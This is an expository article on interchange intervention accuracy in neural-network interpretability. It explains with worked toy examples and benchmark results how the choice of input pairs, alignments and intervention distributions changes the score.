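# How the choice of inputs, variables and patched activations changes interchange intervention accuracy

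## What an interchange intervention accuracy score is

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a measure from interpretability research, which studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers use it to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. They write down the algorithm, pick the place in the network where one of the algorithm's intermediate results should be, and copy the values there from one run of the network into another. They then change the intermediate result in the algorithm in the same way. If the network follows the algorithm, the two outputs match. IIA is the share of such copies for which the outputs match.

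A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. These lists are called hidden states, and the numbers in them are called activations. A language model has a hidden state at every layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its text, and each hidden state contains hundreds or thousands of activations. Anyone with the network's weights can read and overwrite any activation, but the activations aren't labeled with what they represent.

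One way to attach labels is to train a probe, a small classifier that tries to recover some property of the input from a hidden state. But a probe can succeed on information that the network stores and never uses, which is the main reason to prefer interventions. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) compared probing hidden states with overwriting them in a version of the language model BERT fine-tuned to judge the logical relation between two sentences. Probes recovered the relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every location tested, but overwriting changed the answer as that relation should at only a few. IIA measures how often such interventions produce the expected answer.

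### A network small enough to check by hand

A simple example is a task with three input bits, a, b and c, where the correct output is 1 if a and b are both 1, or if c is 1. One algorithm first computes V = a AND b and then outputs V OR c. This algorithm, with a named intermediate variable that can be manipulated, is a high-level model. It determines the output for ordinary inputs, and also what the output would be if V were changed, such as by setting V to 1 on the input (0,0,0).

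An example network has a first layer that holds h1 = a, h2 = b and h3 = c. Its second layer computes g = h1 AND h2 and carries h3 forward, and the output is g OR h3. The network's correct outputs on all eight inputs are, alone, only weak evidence that it computes V, because a network that computed (a OR c) AND (b OR c) would also get all eight right.

An alignment is the claim that a given part of the network's state plays the role of a given high-level variable. The theoretical paper *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines it as non-overlapping sets of network variables, one for each high-level variable, and a function that translates the values of each set into values of its high-level variable. The high-level description leaves out network variables that belong to no set. In the three-bit network, the correct alignment pairs V with g and translates g = 1 into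 V = 1. Pairing V with h1 is wrong but plausible, since h1 feeds into g and equals V whenever b is 1.

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The evaluator runs a model on the base input but sets a variable to the value it takes when the model runs on the source input. The evaluator does this once in the high-level model and once in the network, where it means replacing part of the network's state, and then compares the outputs.

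Let the base be (1,0,0) and the source (1,1,0). The algorithm computes V = 1 on the source. Holding V at 1 while the algorithm processes the base gives 1 OR 0 = 1, so the predicted output is 1, although the ordinary output on the base is 0. Under the correct alignment, the evaluator copies g from the source run into the base run. Since g is 1 in the source run, the network outputs 1 OR 0 = 1, which matches the prediction. Under the wrong alignment, the evaluator copies h1 instead. Because h1 is 1 in both runs, the copy changes nothing, so h2 and g stay at 0 and the network outputs 0 instead of the predicted 1.

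However, passing on one pair is only weak evidence that an alignment is right. With base (1,1,0) and source (0,1,0), the algorithm predicts 0. Copying h1 turns g off and the network also outputs 0, so the wrong alignment passes.

### From single swaps to a score

Three bits make eight inputs and therefore 64 ordered pairs of base and source (the order matters, since swapping the roles of the two inputs makes a different experiment). IIA is a proportion over such pairs. Write A(b; V ← V(s)) for the algorithm's output on base b when V takes its value from source s, and N(b; L ← L(s)) for the network's output on b when the location L takes its state from s. Then, for a set X of inputs,

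IIA = (1 / |X|²) × Σ 1[ N(b; L ← L(s)) = A(b; V ← V(s)) ],

where the sum runs over every b and every s in X, and the bracket counts 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they do not. In the three-bit network, aligning V with g gives agreement on all 64 pairs and an IIA of 1. Aligning V with h1 gives less than 1, and how much less depends on how often the evaluator draws pairs like the first one above.

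This is essentially the formula in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which named the score. The paper's smallest example shows how the score can differ from ordinary accuracy. The task is p AND q. The high-level model copies p into one variable and q into another, then takes their conjunction. The network has two hidden neurons, equal to 0.45p + 0.05q and 0.05p + 0.5q, and it outputs 1 when their sum exceeds 1. It answers all four inputs correctly. When the first neuron's value is copied from source (1,0) into base (0,1), the high-level model takes p = 1 from the source, keeps q = 1 from the base and returns 1, but the network adds 0.45 to 0.5, gets 0.95 and returns 0. Each of the two variables has 16 ordered pairs of base and source inputs, which makes 32 interventions. In six of them the network returns 0 where the high-level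 model returns 1, so the score is 26 out of 32, or 81.25%.

A Stanford AI Lab blog post by developers of the method presents IIA as a stricter test than behavioural evaluation. A network with perfect accuracy but imperfect IIA solves the task well, but its solution is unsystematic when judged against the chosen algorithm. A network can be good at its task and still have a low score, because it may follow a different algorithm or the evaluator may have patched the wrong activations.

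In the three-bit case, both outputs are bits, so they agree when they are equal. A language model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, so agreement has to be defined. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) counts a pair as a success when the network's top-scoring token matches the algorithm's output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) only requires the patched network to score the source's answer above the base's answer. A swap can therefore meet this second criterion but fail the first if a third token scores highest.

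Real tasks also have too many input pairs to test them all, so in practice the sum runs over a sample. Chang and colleagues note that a high IIA supports the proposed correspondence on the evaluated pairs but does not by itself establish that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network.

### Swapping a direction instead of a neuron

In the three-bit network, each quantity has its own activation. This is rare in trained networks, where a variable is often spread over many activations that also carry other information. In that case, copying any set of neurons that changes the variable will also change something else.

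*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with another network for p AND q. Its two hidden neurons hold the input vector (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees, so the first is 0.94p − 0.34q and the second is 0.34p + 0.94q. The output is 1 when their sum exceeds 1.8. The network is always right, but neither neuron holds p or q alone. Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees recovers p and q as separate coordinates. An evaluator can therefore apply this rotation to the base and source states, replace the first coordinate of the base with that of the source, and reverse the rotation before the network continues.

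For a rotation, those steps collapse into one line:

h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b).

Here h_b and h_s are the base and source states at the chosen location, and P is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors, one for each coordinate to be swapped. The product Pᵀ(h_s − h_b) measures how far the two states differ along those columns. Multiplying by P converts these differences into a change to the full state. Adding that change to h_b leaves the base state unchanged in every direction perpendicular to those columns. In the 20-degree network, P has the single column (0.94, 0.34), the direction along which the state moves when p changes.

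If P spans the whole space, PPᵀ is the identity and the formula returns h_s. This is whole-state patching, which copies the entire state at a site from source to base, with nothing learned. The table shows results for the 20-degree network with base (0,1) and two sources. Each cell gives how far the sum is above or below the threshold of 1.8, and then the resulting output.

| Source | Algorithm's prediction after swapping p | Copy the first neuron | Copy the direction (0.94, 0.34) | Copy the whole state |
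|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | −0.26, output 0 | +0.08, output 1 | +0.08, output 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | +0.08, output 1 | +0.08, output 1 | −0.52, output 0 |

Copying one neuron fails on the first source because that neuron carries a mixture of p and q. Copying the whole state fails on the second because it also copies the source's q. Only copying the single direction succeeds on both sources, and it also succeeds on every other pair.

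Here the right direction follows from the weights. In a trained network nobody knows it in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same paper introduced, finds it by gradient descent. The researcher fixes a location and the number of dimensions to swap. For each training pair, the high-level model provides the output the network should give after the swap. The network then runs with the current rotation, and a loss function (cross-entropy, in the paper) measures how far its output is from that target. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the loss. Training changes only the alignment, not the network's weights or the high-level model.

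DAS can score much higher than copying neurons directly. On a task where the network must decide whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, both equal or both unequal, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for a causal model with one variable per pair. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60. The rotation in DAS is one kind of alignment map, an invertible function applied to the state before part of it is swapped. The definition also allows other linear maps and nonlinear ones.

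### Where the score came from and who uses it

Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts used interchange interventions in 2020. A year later, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* turned them into a general procedure of stating a high-level model, searching for an alignment and testing it with swaps. That paper did not yet report IIA. Geiger and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples, ran the swap on all one million ordered pairs, and linked two examples whenever the swap succeeded in both directions. They measured partial success by the size of the largest group in which all the examples were linked to each other, counting only groups with at least one pair for which the swap should change the output.

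*Inducing Causal Structure* introduced the plain proportion in December 2021 and used it to help evaluate networks trained to follow a given algorithm. In 2023, DAS used the score to evaluate learned alignments. The theoretical paper of the same year replaced the uniform count over all pairs with an average under a probability distribution over interventions that the evaluator chooses.

Benchmarks have since used the score to rank methods. The most prominent is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). One of its two tracks tests how well methods locate a named variable inside a language model. That track's arithmetic task has the same structure as the three-bit example. The high-level model for two-digit addition contains a variable for the carry. With base 17 + 25 and source 30 + 47, the intervention changes the carry from 1 to 0, so the high-level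 model outputs 32 instead of 42. An alignment is correct on that pair if the patched language model also outputs 32. The track ranks methods by IIA on every task but one, where it compares output scores directly.

When Google's Gemma-2 2B answers multiple-choice questions, for instance, the variable to find is the position of the correct answer in the list. Averaged over layers, DAS scored 79%, a learned mask over individual activations scored 56%, and whole-state patching scored 43%. Mueller and colleagues conclude from results like these that DAS performs best at locating variables. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) tests a new method on the benchmark's causal-variable tasks, using the number of dimensions from the official DAS baseline. At one site for the answer-position variable, each evaluation pair accounted for 0.8 percentage points of the score.

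The 79% for DAS is an average over layers. At the best layer, the same method scored 96% on the same model and variable. A reader can't tell from either figure alone which bases and sources the evaluators used, or whether they first discarded inputs that the network gets wrong, as MIB does. The reader also can't tell which variable they swapped, at which layer and token, whether the patched states resemble any that the network produces by itself, or whether gradient descent had already tuned the swapped directions to make the patched outputs match the algorithm's. Each of these choices can change the score even when the network and the algorithm stay the same.

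## The score as an average over chosen interventions

If V is wrongly aligned with h1 in the three-bit network, the network and the algorithm disagree on 8 of the 64 ordered pairs. In all eight, the base has c = 0, the source has a = 1, and the two differ in b. Counting every pair equally gives an IIA of 56/64, or 0.875. With the same network, algorithm and alignment, the IIA would be 0 if an evaluator drew only those eight pairs and 1 if the evaluator drew none of them.

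So the score depends on one more thing, the intervention distribution P. These are the probabilities with which the evaluator draws base inputs, source inputs and variables to swap. Let m(i) be 1 if the network and the high-level model give the same output under intervention i, and 0 if they don't. Then

IIA under P = Σ P(i) × m(i),

where the sum runs over all interventions. The plain proportion over all pairs is the case in which every P(i) is equal.

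### Many network states for one value

Theorists were already working with distributions over interventions before IIA had a name. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, asked how closely a coarse causal model matches a detailed one. Their measure starts from an intervention on the detailed model and compares two ways of getting a coarse result from it. One is to run the detailed model under the intervention and translate the resulting state into the coarse variables. The other is to translate the intervention and run the coarse model. Let L be the detailed model, H the coarse one, u an input, τ the translation of states and ω the translation of interventions. The error is

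max over i and u of d( τ(L(u, i)), H(u, ω(i)) ),

where d is a distance between coarse states. (The full definition also translates u into an input for the coarse model, using whichever translation gives the smallest error.) H is an α-approximate abstraction of L if the error is at most α, and an error of zero is equivalent to exact abstraction. Beckers and colleagues leave d open on purpose, since researchers with different interests will care about different mistakes.

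This definition takes the worst case, which they consider too strict for many purposes. Their example is setting a room to 70°F. Superheating one corner and freezing the rest could make the average 70°F, but nobody who turns on a heater intends this. A heater with a fan will most likely warm the room fairly evenly, and a fair test of the coarse model should use that knowledge.

They therefore add a distribution Pr(i | y), the probability that someone who carries out the coarse intervention y does it by means of the detailed intervention i. It is above zero exactly for those i that ω translates into y. The error becomes

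max over y of Σ Pr(u) × Pr(i | y) × d( τ(L(u, i)), H(u, ω(i)) ),

where the sum runs over u and i. This averages over the inputs and over the ways of carrying out y, but it keeps the maximum over the coarse interventions themselves. (In Beckers and colleagues' usage, "intervention distribution" refers to the choice of i and y only. The inputs have a separate distribution.)

Neural networks have the same ambiguity as the room. "Set the carry to 1" is a single intervention in the high-level model of addition, but in the network it has one version for each distinct state among sources with a carry. An evaluator chooses Pr(i | y) by deciding how to sample sources.

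An invented adder for two-digit numbers shows how much this can matter. One of its activations is 0 when the ones digits sum to less than 10, 0.4 when they sum to exactly 10, and 1 when they sum to more. Later computation adds a carry if the activation exceeds 0.5, so the adder wrongly drops the carry on sums like 14 + 26. The values 0.4 and 1 both stand for a carry of 1. Copying 0.4 from a source fails on every base, while copying 0 or 1 always works. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 produce a carry, and 9 of those 45 sum to exactly 10. With all digits equally likely, and a distance of 1 for different outputs and 0 for equal ones, the same adder gets three very different errors:

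| How the errors are combined | Error of the adder |
|---|---|
| Worst intervention and worst input | 1 |
| Average for each value of the carry, then the worse of the two values | 9/45 = 0.20 |
| Average over everything | 9/100 = 0.09 |

The last row gives an IIA of 0.91. If the evaluator still draws 45% of sources with a carry, but half of those now have ones digits that sum to exactly 10, the middle figure rises to 0.50 and the IIA falls to 0.775.

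### What the definition of IIA leaves to the evaluator

The journal version of the theoretical paper by Geiger and colleagues, published in 2025, derives IIA from a more general measure that they call an approximate transformation. To get a number out of it, the user has to supply three things: a function Sim that compares two high-level states, a distribution P over interventions, and a statistic S that turns the resulting comparisons into one number. With L(i) and H(ω(i)) for the states that the two models reach under corresponding interventions, the measure is

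S over i drawn from P of Sim( τ(L(i)), H(ω(i)) ).

The user also picks the cutoff at which the approximation is good enough. One of the paper's examples effectively compares the last digit of a sum with the sum of the two last digits. These differ by 10 for the 45 of 100 digit pairs that produce a carry, and are equal otherwise. With the absolute difference as Sim and the mean as S, the result is 4.5. Using the maximum as S would give 10, and the fraction of exact matches would be 0.55.

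IIA fixes two of these choices. Sim is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't, and S is the mean. IIA leaves open P and the alignment, which determines both τ and ω. P can be any distribution over interventions that the alignment can translate. It need not be uniform, resemble the data the network is used on, or give every kind of swap a reasonable share.

Even uniform sampling can favor one kind of intervention. Geiger and colleagues describe a small version of the task with two pairs of objects, each object having one of three shapes, which gives 81 inputs. Swapping one of the two intermediate variables requires a base and a source, which allows 6,561 combinations. Swapping both variables from separate sources allows 531,441. If an evaluator drew uniformly from all the permitted interventions, more than 97% of the draws would be double swaps. A network that passed all of these could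 score above 0.97 even if it failed whenever only one variable was swapped.

P can also make the test uninformative about the alignment. If the evaluator always pairs each input with itself as base and source, the copy replaces each value with itself, and both models give their ordinary outputs. Geiger and colleagues point out that IIA is then just input-output accuracy, the share of inputs on which the network agrees with the high-level model. If the high-level model always gives the right answer, this is the network's accuracy on the task. The alignment makes no difference, so aligning V with h1 scores 1. When base and source are sampled uniformly from n inputs, these identical pairs have a total weight of 1/n, which is 8 of the 64 pairs in the three-bit network but one pair in a thousand for a set of 1,000 inputs.

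### What exact abstraction requires

Exact abstraction doesn't depend on P because it requires the two models to agree on every permitted intervention. A single failure among a million swaps rules it out. It also requires agreement on all the high-level variables, whereas IIA compares only the outputs. If the high-level model has another variable between the swapped one and the output, the network could get that variable wrong and still produce the right output.

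"Every permitted intervention" is a narrower set than it may seem. In the construction that Geiger and colleagues use for interchange interventions, a state at the aligned location has a high-level meaning only if some input produces it. The state then gets whatever value the high-level variable has on that input. In the invented adder, 0, 0.4 and 1 have a meaning and 0.7 has none. No source produces 0.7, so no interchange intervention can test it, and exact abstraction in this sense doesn't depend on what the adder would do with it. (This concerns only the copied part. Once it is combined with the rest of the base state, the full hidden state can still be one that no input produces.)

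The construction fails if two inputs produce the same state but differ in the high-level variable. For example, h1 is 1 on both (1,0,0) and (1,1,0), although V differs. The alignment is therefore invalid under the theory, and no swap is needed to show this. Computing the proportion over input pairs still gives 0.875, because the prediction comes from the source input and not from the copied value. So an alignment can have a high IIA even if there is no consistent translation between states and values.

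### Averages, worst cases and options in between

Later work on causal abstraction has used both averages and worst cases. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, 2023) takes the worst case, following a framework that Eigil Rischel proposed in 2020. In its introductory example, one laboratory models smoking, tar deposits and lung cancer, and another leaves out the tar. For an intervention on one set of variables and its effect on another, the paper compares two results. One comes from intervening in the detailed model and translating the outcome into the simpler model, and the other from translating the intervention first and then applying it in the simpler model. The error is the Jensen–Shannon distance between them, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The overall error is the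 largest one across all choices of the two sets. Users can also restrict the comparison to meaningful or relevant interventions, so the score still depends on which interventions they choose, even though a worst case doesn't need probabilities.

*Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) instead uses an average to measure how well a surrogate, a cheap approximation, matches an expensive simulation of many interacting individuals. The error is the expected difference between the two models when interventions are drawn from a fixed distribution. Policymakers know that they are more likely to consider some policies than others, and the distribution can reflect that. If the average error is zero, the two models agree on every intervention except possibly a set with probability zero. If there are also finitely many interventions, all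 with positive probability, the models agree on every one. A small average error also limits how common large errors can be. If the mean error is 0.02, an intervention drawn from the distribution has at most a 10% chance of an error of 0.2 or more.

An experiment by Dyer and colleagues shows how much the distribution can matter outside toy examples. They simulated an epidemic on a grid, trained surrogates either on runs without lockdowns or on a mixture that included lockdowns, and tested each surrogate on both kinds of data. Among surrogates based on a recurrent neural network, the one trained without lockdowns had a lower median error on the test set without lockdowns than the one trained on the mixture (0.29 against 0.41). On the mixed test set, its error was about 17 times as high, at 4.94, while the one trained on the mixture had an error of 0.35. Which surrogate looked better therefore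 depended on the test distribution. In one example, another surrogate trained without lockdowns predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections.

Reporting only the worst case would be nearly useless for IIA. Each swap either matches or fails, so the minimum over individual swaps is 1 for a perfect alignment and 0 for any other. The invented adder would therefore get the same score as a network that fails on every pair. An average gives the two different scores, but it can stay high despite a rare kind of failure.

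An evaluator can combine the average and the worst case by choosing several distributions, computing IIA under each and reporting the lowest result. The distributions could represent different environments, such as sums written in digits and sums written in words. The score is the ordinary average if there is only one distribution, and the worst case if every swap has its own. The evaluator has to justify the set of distributions, but doesn't have to claim that any one of them is the right one.

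### How far a score carries over to another distribution

Suppose an evaluator reports IIA for swaps drawn from a distribution P, but a reader cares about swaps drawn from a different distribution Q. If the network, the high-level model and the alignment stay fixed, two bounds limit how much the score can change between P and Q.

The difference between the two scores is Σ (P(i) − Q(i)) × m(i). Since m(i) is either 0 or 1, this sum is largest when m(i) is 1 exactly where P(i) exceeds Q(i). It then equals the total amount by which P exceeds Q. That amount is the total variation distance between the distributions, or ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|. The same argument with P and Q exchanged covers the other direction. So

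|IIA under P − IIA under Q| ≤ total variation distance between P and Q.

The other bound uses the ratio of the probabilities. Suppose Q(i) is never more than c times P(i). The error under Q is the sum of Q(i) over the failing swaps. Replacing each Q(i) by c × P(i) can only increase that sum, which gives

1 − IIA under Q ≤ c × (1 − IIA under P).

An IIA of 0.98 means an error of 0.02, so with c = 10 the error under Q can be as high as 0.20, and the guaranteed IIA is only 0.80. A ratio of 10 is easy to reach, because restricting Q to a kind of pair that makes up a tenth of the evaluator's draws multiplies the probability of each such pair by 10. An overall score of 0.98 is therefore compatible with 0.80 on a tenth of the pairs, which is one reason to report scores by subgroup.

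We can check both bounds on the three-bit network with the wrong alignment. Let P be uniform over all 64 pairs and Q uniform over the 32 pairs whose base has input bit c = 0. All eight failures are among those 32, so the IIA falls from 0.875 under P to 0.75 under Q. Q gives each of its pairs twice the probability that P does, so the ratio bound allows the error to at most double, and it does, from 0.125 to 0.25. The total variation distance is 0.5, so that bound would have allowed a larger drop, to 0.375. If Q instead covers only the eight failing pairs, the distance is 7/8 and the IIA drops by that full amount, to 0.

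The ratio bound is usually more useful when the reported score is high. In the example with 0.98, if Q is P restricted to a tenth of its probability, the total variation distance is 0.9 and the distance bound guarantees a score of only 0.08. But if Q includes swaps that have zero probability under P, no finite c exists and the ratio bound fails. The distance bound still applies. For example, if Q is a mixture of 97% draws from P and 3% swaps outside P, the distance is 0.03 and a score of 0.98 can fall no lower than 0.95. If most of the swaps that matter to the reader are missing from P, neither bound helps much, and the only remedy is to run those swaps.

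### Why pairs are not independent observations

The bounds apply to the true scores under P and Q, but an evaluator estimates the score under P from a sample. The usual way of forming pairs makes this estimate look more precise than it is.

With n inputs, there are n(n−1) ordered pairs of a base and a different source, so a hundred inputs give 9,900 pairs. These pairs are not independent trials, which the standard formula for the error of a proportion assumes, because each input occurs in 2(n−1) of them, half as base and half as source. An input with an unusual hidden state can make the intervention fail in every pair where it is the source.

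The invented adder is an extreme case because whether a swap fails depends only on the source. In a random sample of 100 inputs, the IIA over all 9,900 pairs is the share of the 100 inputs whose ones digits don't sum to 10. The standard error is √(0.91 × 0.09 / 100), or 0.029. Treating the pairs as independent would replace the 100 in this formula with 9,900 and give 0.0029. The 95% confidence interval would then be reported as 0.91 ± 0.006 instead of about 0.91 ± 0.056.

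For other networks, the gap depends on how much inputs differ in their success rates. Let r(x) be the average success of input x as a base plus its average success as a source. For large n, the variance of the score is approximately the variance of r(x) divided by n. (An average of this kind, taken over all pairs from one sample, is called a U-statistic.) The dependence between pairs adds little variance if all inputs have nearly the same r(x), but if a few inputs cause most of the failures, the number of inputs matters far more than the number of pairs. For example, if failures in the 2021 experiment with a million ordered pairs had depended only on the source, those pairs would have given only as much information as 1,000 independent observations, one for each example.

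It is still better to keep all the pairs and compute the interval from the variance of r(x), or by repeatedly resampling the inputs, with all the pairs they form, instead of resampling individual pairs. Splitting the adder's 100 inputs into 50 separate pairs would make the observations independent, but it would widen the interval to about ±0.079. When running the network on new inputs takes little compute, the evaluator can also draw a fresh base and source for every trial.

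The ratio bound multiplies any such sampling error by c. For example, if failures again depend only on the source, an observed IIA of 0.98 on all 159,600 pairs from 400 inputs has a standard error of 0.007, and the 95% interval extends down to about 0.966. With c = 10, using that lower limit instead of the observed IIA reduces the guarantee from 0.80 to about 0.66.

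## Choosing the base and source inputs

The alignment of V with h1 showed that the choice of pairs alone can change the IIA from 0 to 1. Published studies pair their inputs in very different ways, and the three-bit network is small enough that we can work out exactly what each kind of pair can detect.

### The wrong alignment on different pairs

The subscript b marks the base's bits and the subscript s marks the source's. The algorithm takes V from the source and c from the base, so it predicts (a_s AND b_s) OR c_b. Copying h1 brings only a from the source, so the network outputs (a_s AND b_b) OR c_b. The two agree whenever c_b is 1, because both are then 1, and whenever a_s is 0, because both then equal c_b. They differ only when c_b = 0, a_s = 1 and b_b ≠ b_s, which accounts for the eight failures that lower the IIA to 0.875.

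If the base and source inputs differ only in a, then b_b equals b_s, so the wrong alignment always scores 1. An evaluator might prefer such pairs because a single change looks like the cleanest experiment.

The score also depends on the share of output-changing pairs, in which the high-level model predicts that the swap changes the base output. These pairs must have c_b = 0, since otherwise the output is 1 whatever V is, and V must differ between base and source. V is 1 on a quarter of the inputs, so it differs in 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8 of the pairs. Half of those have c_b = 0, which gives 12 output-changing pairs out of 64. The wrong alignment passes on six of the 12, so it scores 0.5 on output-changing pairs.

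Its other two failures occur where the output should stay the same. In both, the base is (0,1,0) and the source has a = 1 and b = 0. V is 0 on both inputs, so the algorithm's output stays at 0. But copying h1 combines the source's a with the base's b, which turns g on and changes the network's output to 1. Pairs whose output should stay the same therefore test whether the swap has side effects, while output-changing pairs test whether a location carries the variable.

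### Doing nothing and copying everything

The null score is the IIA of an intervention that does nothing to the network. The network then gives its ordinary answer to the base input, which is right on every unchanged pair and wrong on every output-changing pair. Over all 64 pairs, the null score is 52/64, or 0.8125. The wrong alignment scores 0.875, which is only four more pairs correct, because it gets six output-changing pairs right but two unchanged pairs wrong.

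Whole-state patching makes the opposite mistake. It gives the source's own answer, V_s OR c_s, when the prediction is V_s OR c_b. Here V_s is the source's value of V. The two answers differ when V_s is 0 and the inputs have different values of c, which happens in 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 of the pairs. Whole-state patching therefore scores 0.625, which is lower than the score from patching nothing. But it scores 1 if the evaluator only uses sources with c_s = c_b.

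| Pairs | Number | Do nothing | Copy h1 | Copy the whole state | Copy g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.8125 | 0.875 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Output-changing | 12 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Unchanged | 52 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Same c in base and source | 32 | 0.8125 | 0.875 | 1 | 1 |
| Differing only in a | 8 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c_b = 0, a_s = 1, b_b ≠ b_s | 8 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

The correct alignment scores 1 in every row, so no choice of pairs can lower its score. But the ranking of the wrong interventions changes from row to row. Copying h1 scores higher than copying the whole state on all pairs, but lower on the output-changing pairs.

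If p is the share of output-changing pairs, C the score on them and U the score on the rest, then

IIA = p × C + (1 − p) × U,

and the null score is 1 − p. For the wrong alignment, C is 0.5 and U is 0.96. An evaluator who makes half the pairs output-changing, but otherwise samples as before, gets an IIA of 0.73. With only 5% output-changing pairs, the IIA is 0.94. Reporting p, C and U separately avoids this ambiguity, and a reader who has only the IIA at least needs the null score to interpret it.

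If the network answers every input correctly, an evaluator can work out two columns of the table without running any swaps. The null score is the share of pairs whose expected answer matches the base's answer. The score for copying everything is the share whose expected answer matches the source's answer. On those matching pairs, the expected answer is the same whether the swap moves one variable or all of them.

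The most informative pairs are those where the expected answer after the swap differs from the ordinary outputs of both the base and the source. The three-bit task has only three such pairs, all with base (1,1,0) and a source with c = 1 and V = 0. Both inputs ordinarily give 1, but the swap should give 0, so a patch that changes nothing and a patch that copies everything from the source both fail. Such pairs are rare here because there are only two possible outputs. In tasks with more possible outputs, the evaluator can make them common.

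### Variables that change together

Pairs can also fail to separate two variables that always change together. Suppose the evaluator only uses inputs on which V equals c, which are (0,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,0,0) and (1,1,1), and aligns V with h3, which holds c and plays no part in computing V. Copying h3 gives the output V_b OR c_s, while the predicted output is V_s OR c_b. Since c equals V on both inputs, the two outputs always match, and the alignment scores 1 on all 16 pairs. On the full set of 64 pairs it scores 34/64, or 0.53.

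The multiple-choice task in the MIB benchmark has two variables that are easy to confuse in this way, the position of the correct option and the letter that labels it. In an example from *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, the base labels its options X, C, P and A, and the second option, C, is correct. The source labels its options K, B, Q and D, and the fourth option, D, is correct. Swapping in the source's position should produce A, the base's label for its fourth option, whereas swapping in the source's letter should produce D.

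MIB includes pairs that differ in the position of the answer, in the option letters, or in both. If only the position differs, swapping the position and swapping the letter should both produce the source's answer. If only the letters differ, swapping the position should not change the output. Only pairs that differ in both have a different expected answer for each swap and require both swaps to change the output.

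The scores for the position variable follow the same pattern. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* reports them for Gemma-2 2B at layer 17, both for DAS and for the paper's own method, which trains a subspace on randomly paired prompts:

| What differs between base and source | Expected answer after swapping the position | DAS | Subspace from random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | The source's own answer | 100% | 100% |
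| Letters only | The base's own answer | 89.5% | 91.4% |
| Both | Usually neither | 85.6% | 79.3% |
| Unweighted mean | | 91.7% | 90.2% |

Leaving the network unpatched scores 33.3% on the unweighted mean, because it passes on one group out of three. Whole-state patching averages 44% on this variable in the version of MIB's results that *Programmable Semantic Interventions* quotes, only about eleven points better. The two trained methods are 1.5 points apart on the mean and 6.3 points apart on the pairs that differ in both.

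An evaluator has to measure the whole-state control in a language model, even though its value in the three-bit network follows from the pair list alone. Copying the state at one token and layer leaves the base's other tokens in place, and later layers can still read them. On pairs that differ in both respects, with the source's letter different from the expected one, copying the full state at layer 17 gave the expected answer 45.5% of the time and the source's own letter 13.6% of the time. DAS gave the expected answer on 77.3% of these pairs.

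### Null scores in the other MIB tasks

For two-digit addition, half of MIB's pairs are random, and the carry changes in about half of those. The other pairs are designed so that the carry always changes while much of the input stays the same, as with base 17 + 75 and source 11 + 71. The null score is therefore about 25%. A random subspace with as many dimensions as DAS uses scores 26%, so the 31% that DAS averages on Gemma-2 2B is weak evidence that the model has a carry variable.

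The designed example also has a weakness, because a method that copied all the model's information about the source would pass. Removing the carry from the base, 17 + 75, changes the answer from 92 to 82, which is also the answer to the source, 11 + 71. The pair from the first section, base 17 + 25 and source 30 + 47, is a better test because the expected answer of 32 differs from both ordinary answers, 42 and 77.

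RAVEL, another MIB task, asks for the continent, country or language of a city. Swapping the country should change the answer to a question about the country and leave the answers about continent and language alone. In MIB, half of the base prompts ask about the swapped attribute, and the other half test for side effects. Half of the sources ask about a different attribute than the base does, and the rest are Wikipedia sentences that mention a city. The next word in these sources usually isn't the expected answer, so copying everything from the source is much less likely to pass by accident.

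On Gemma-2 2B, DAS averages 57% accuracy for the country variable, compared with 50% for a random subspace and 49% for whole-state patching. For the continent variable, the averages are 75%, 61% and 48%. The random subspace probably does better on continents because two cities are more likely to share a continent than a country, and when they share one, the answer shouldn't change. As in the three-bit network, whole-state patching is less accurate than an intervention that has almost no effect.

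The null score is even higher in the task where GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should choose the name that appears only once. One variable is the position of the repeated name and the other is its identity. In the high-level model, swapping the identity variable never changes which name is chosen, so doing nothing has an IIA of 100%. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, DAS scored 98.8% and whole-state patching 95.7%, both lower than doing nothing. IIA can't show whether a method has found this variable, so MIB instead measures the error in the difference between the two names' output scores.

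For the position variable, accuracy is 33.3% with no intervention and 79.0% with DAS. Copying the full outputs of the same attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) gives 77.2%. Most of the gain over no intervention therefore comes from patching the right heads, and the subspace DAS learns adds 1.8 points.

### Mixing two sequences

Tasks with longer outputs let an evaluator test for the variable and for side effects with the same pair of inputs. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat up to nine random tokens and asked whether the final hidden state stores each position in its own subspace.

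Each pair was built from a target, the sequence that the network should produce after the swap. Each position in the target was selected with a 50% chance. The base is a copy of the target with random tokens at the selected positions, and the source is a copy with random tokens at the other positions. For example, if the target is (b, d, a, c) and the first and third positions are selected, the base could be (X, d, Y, c) and the source (b, 4, a, 1). Swapping the selected positions from the source into the base should then give the target.

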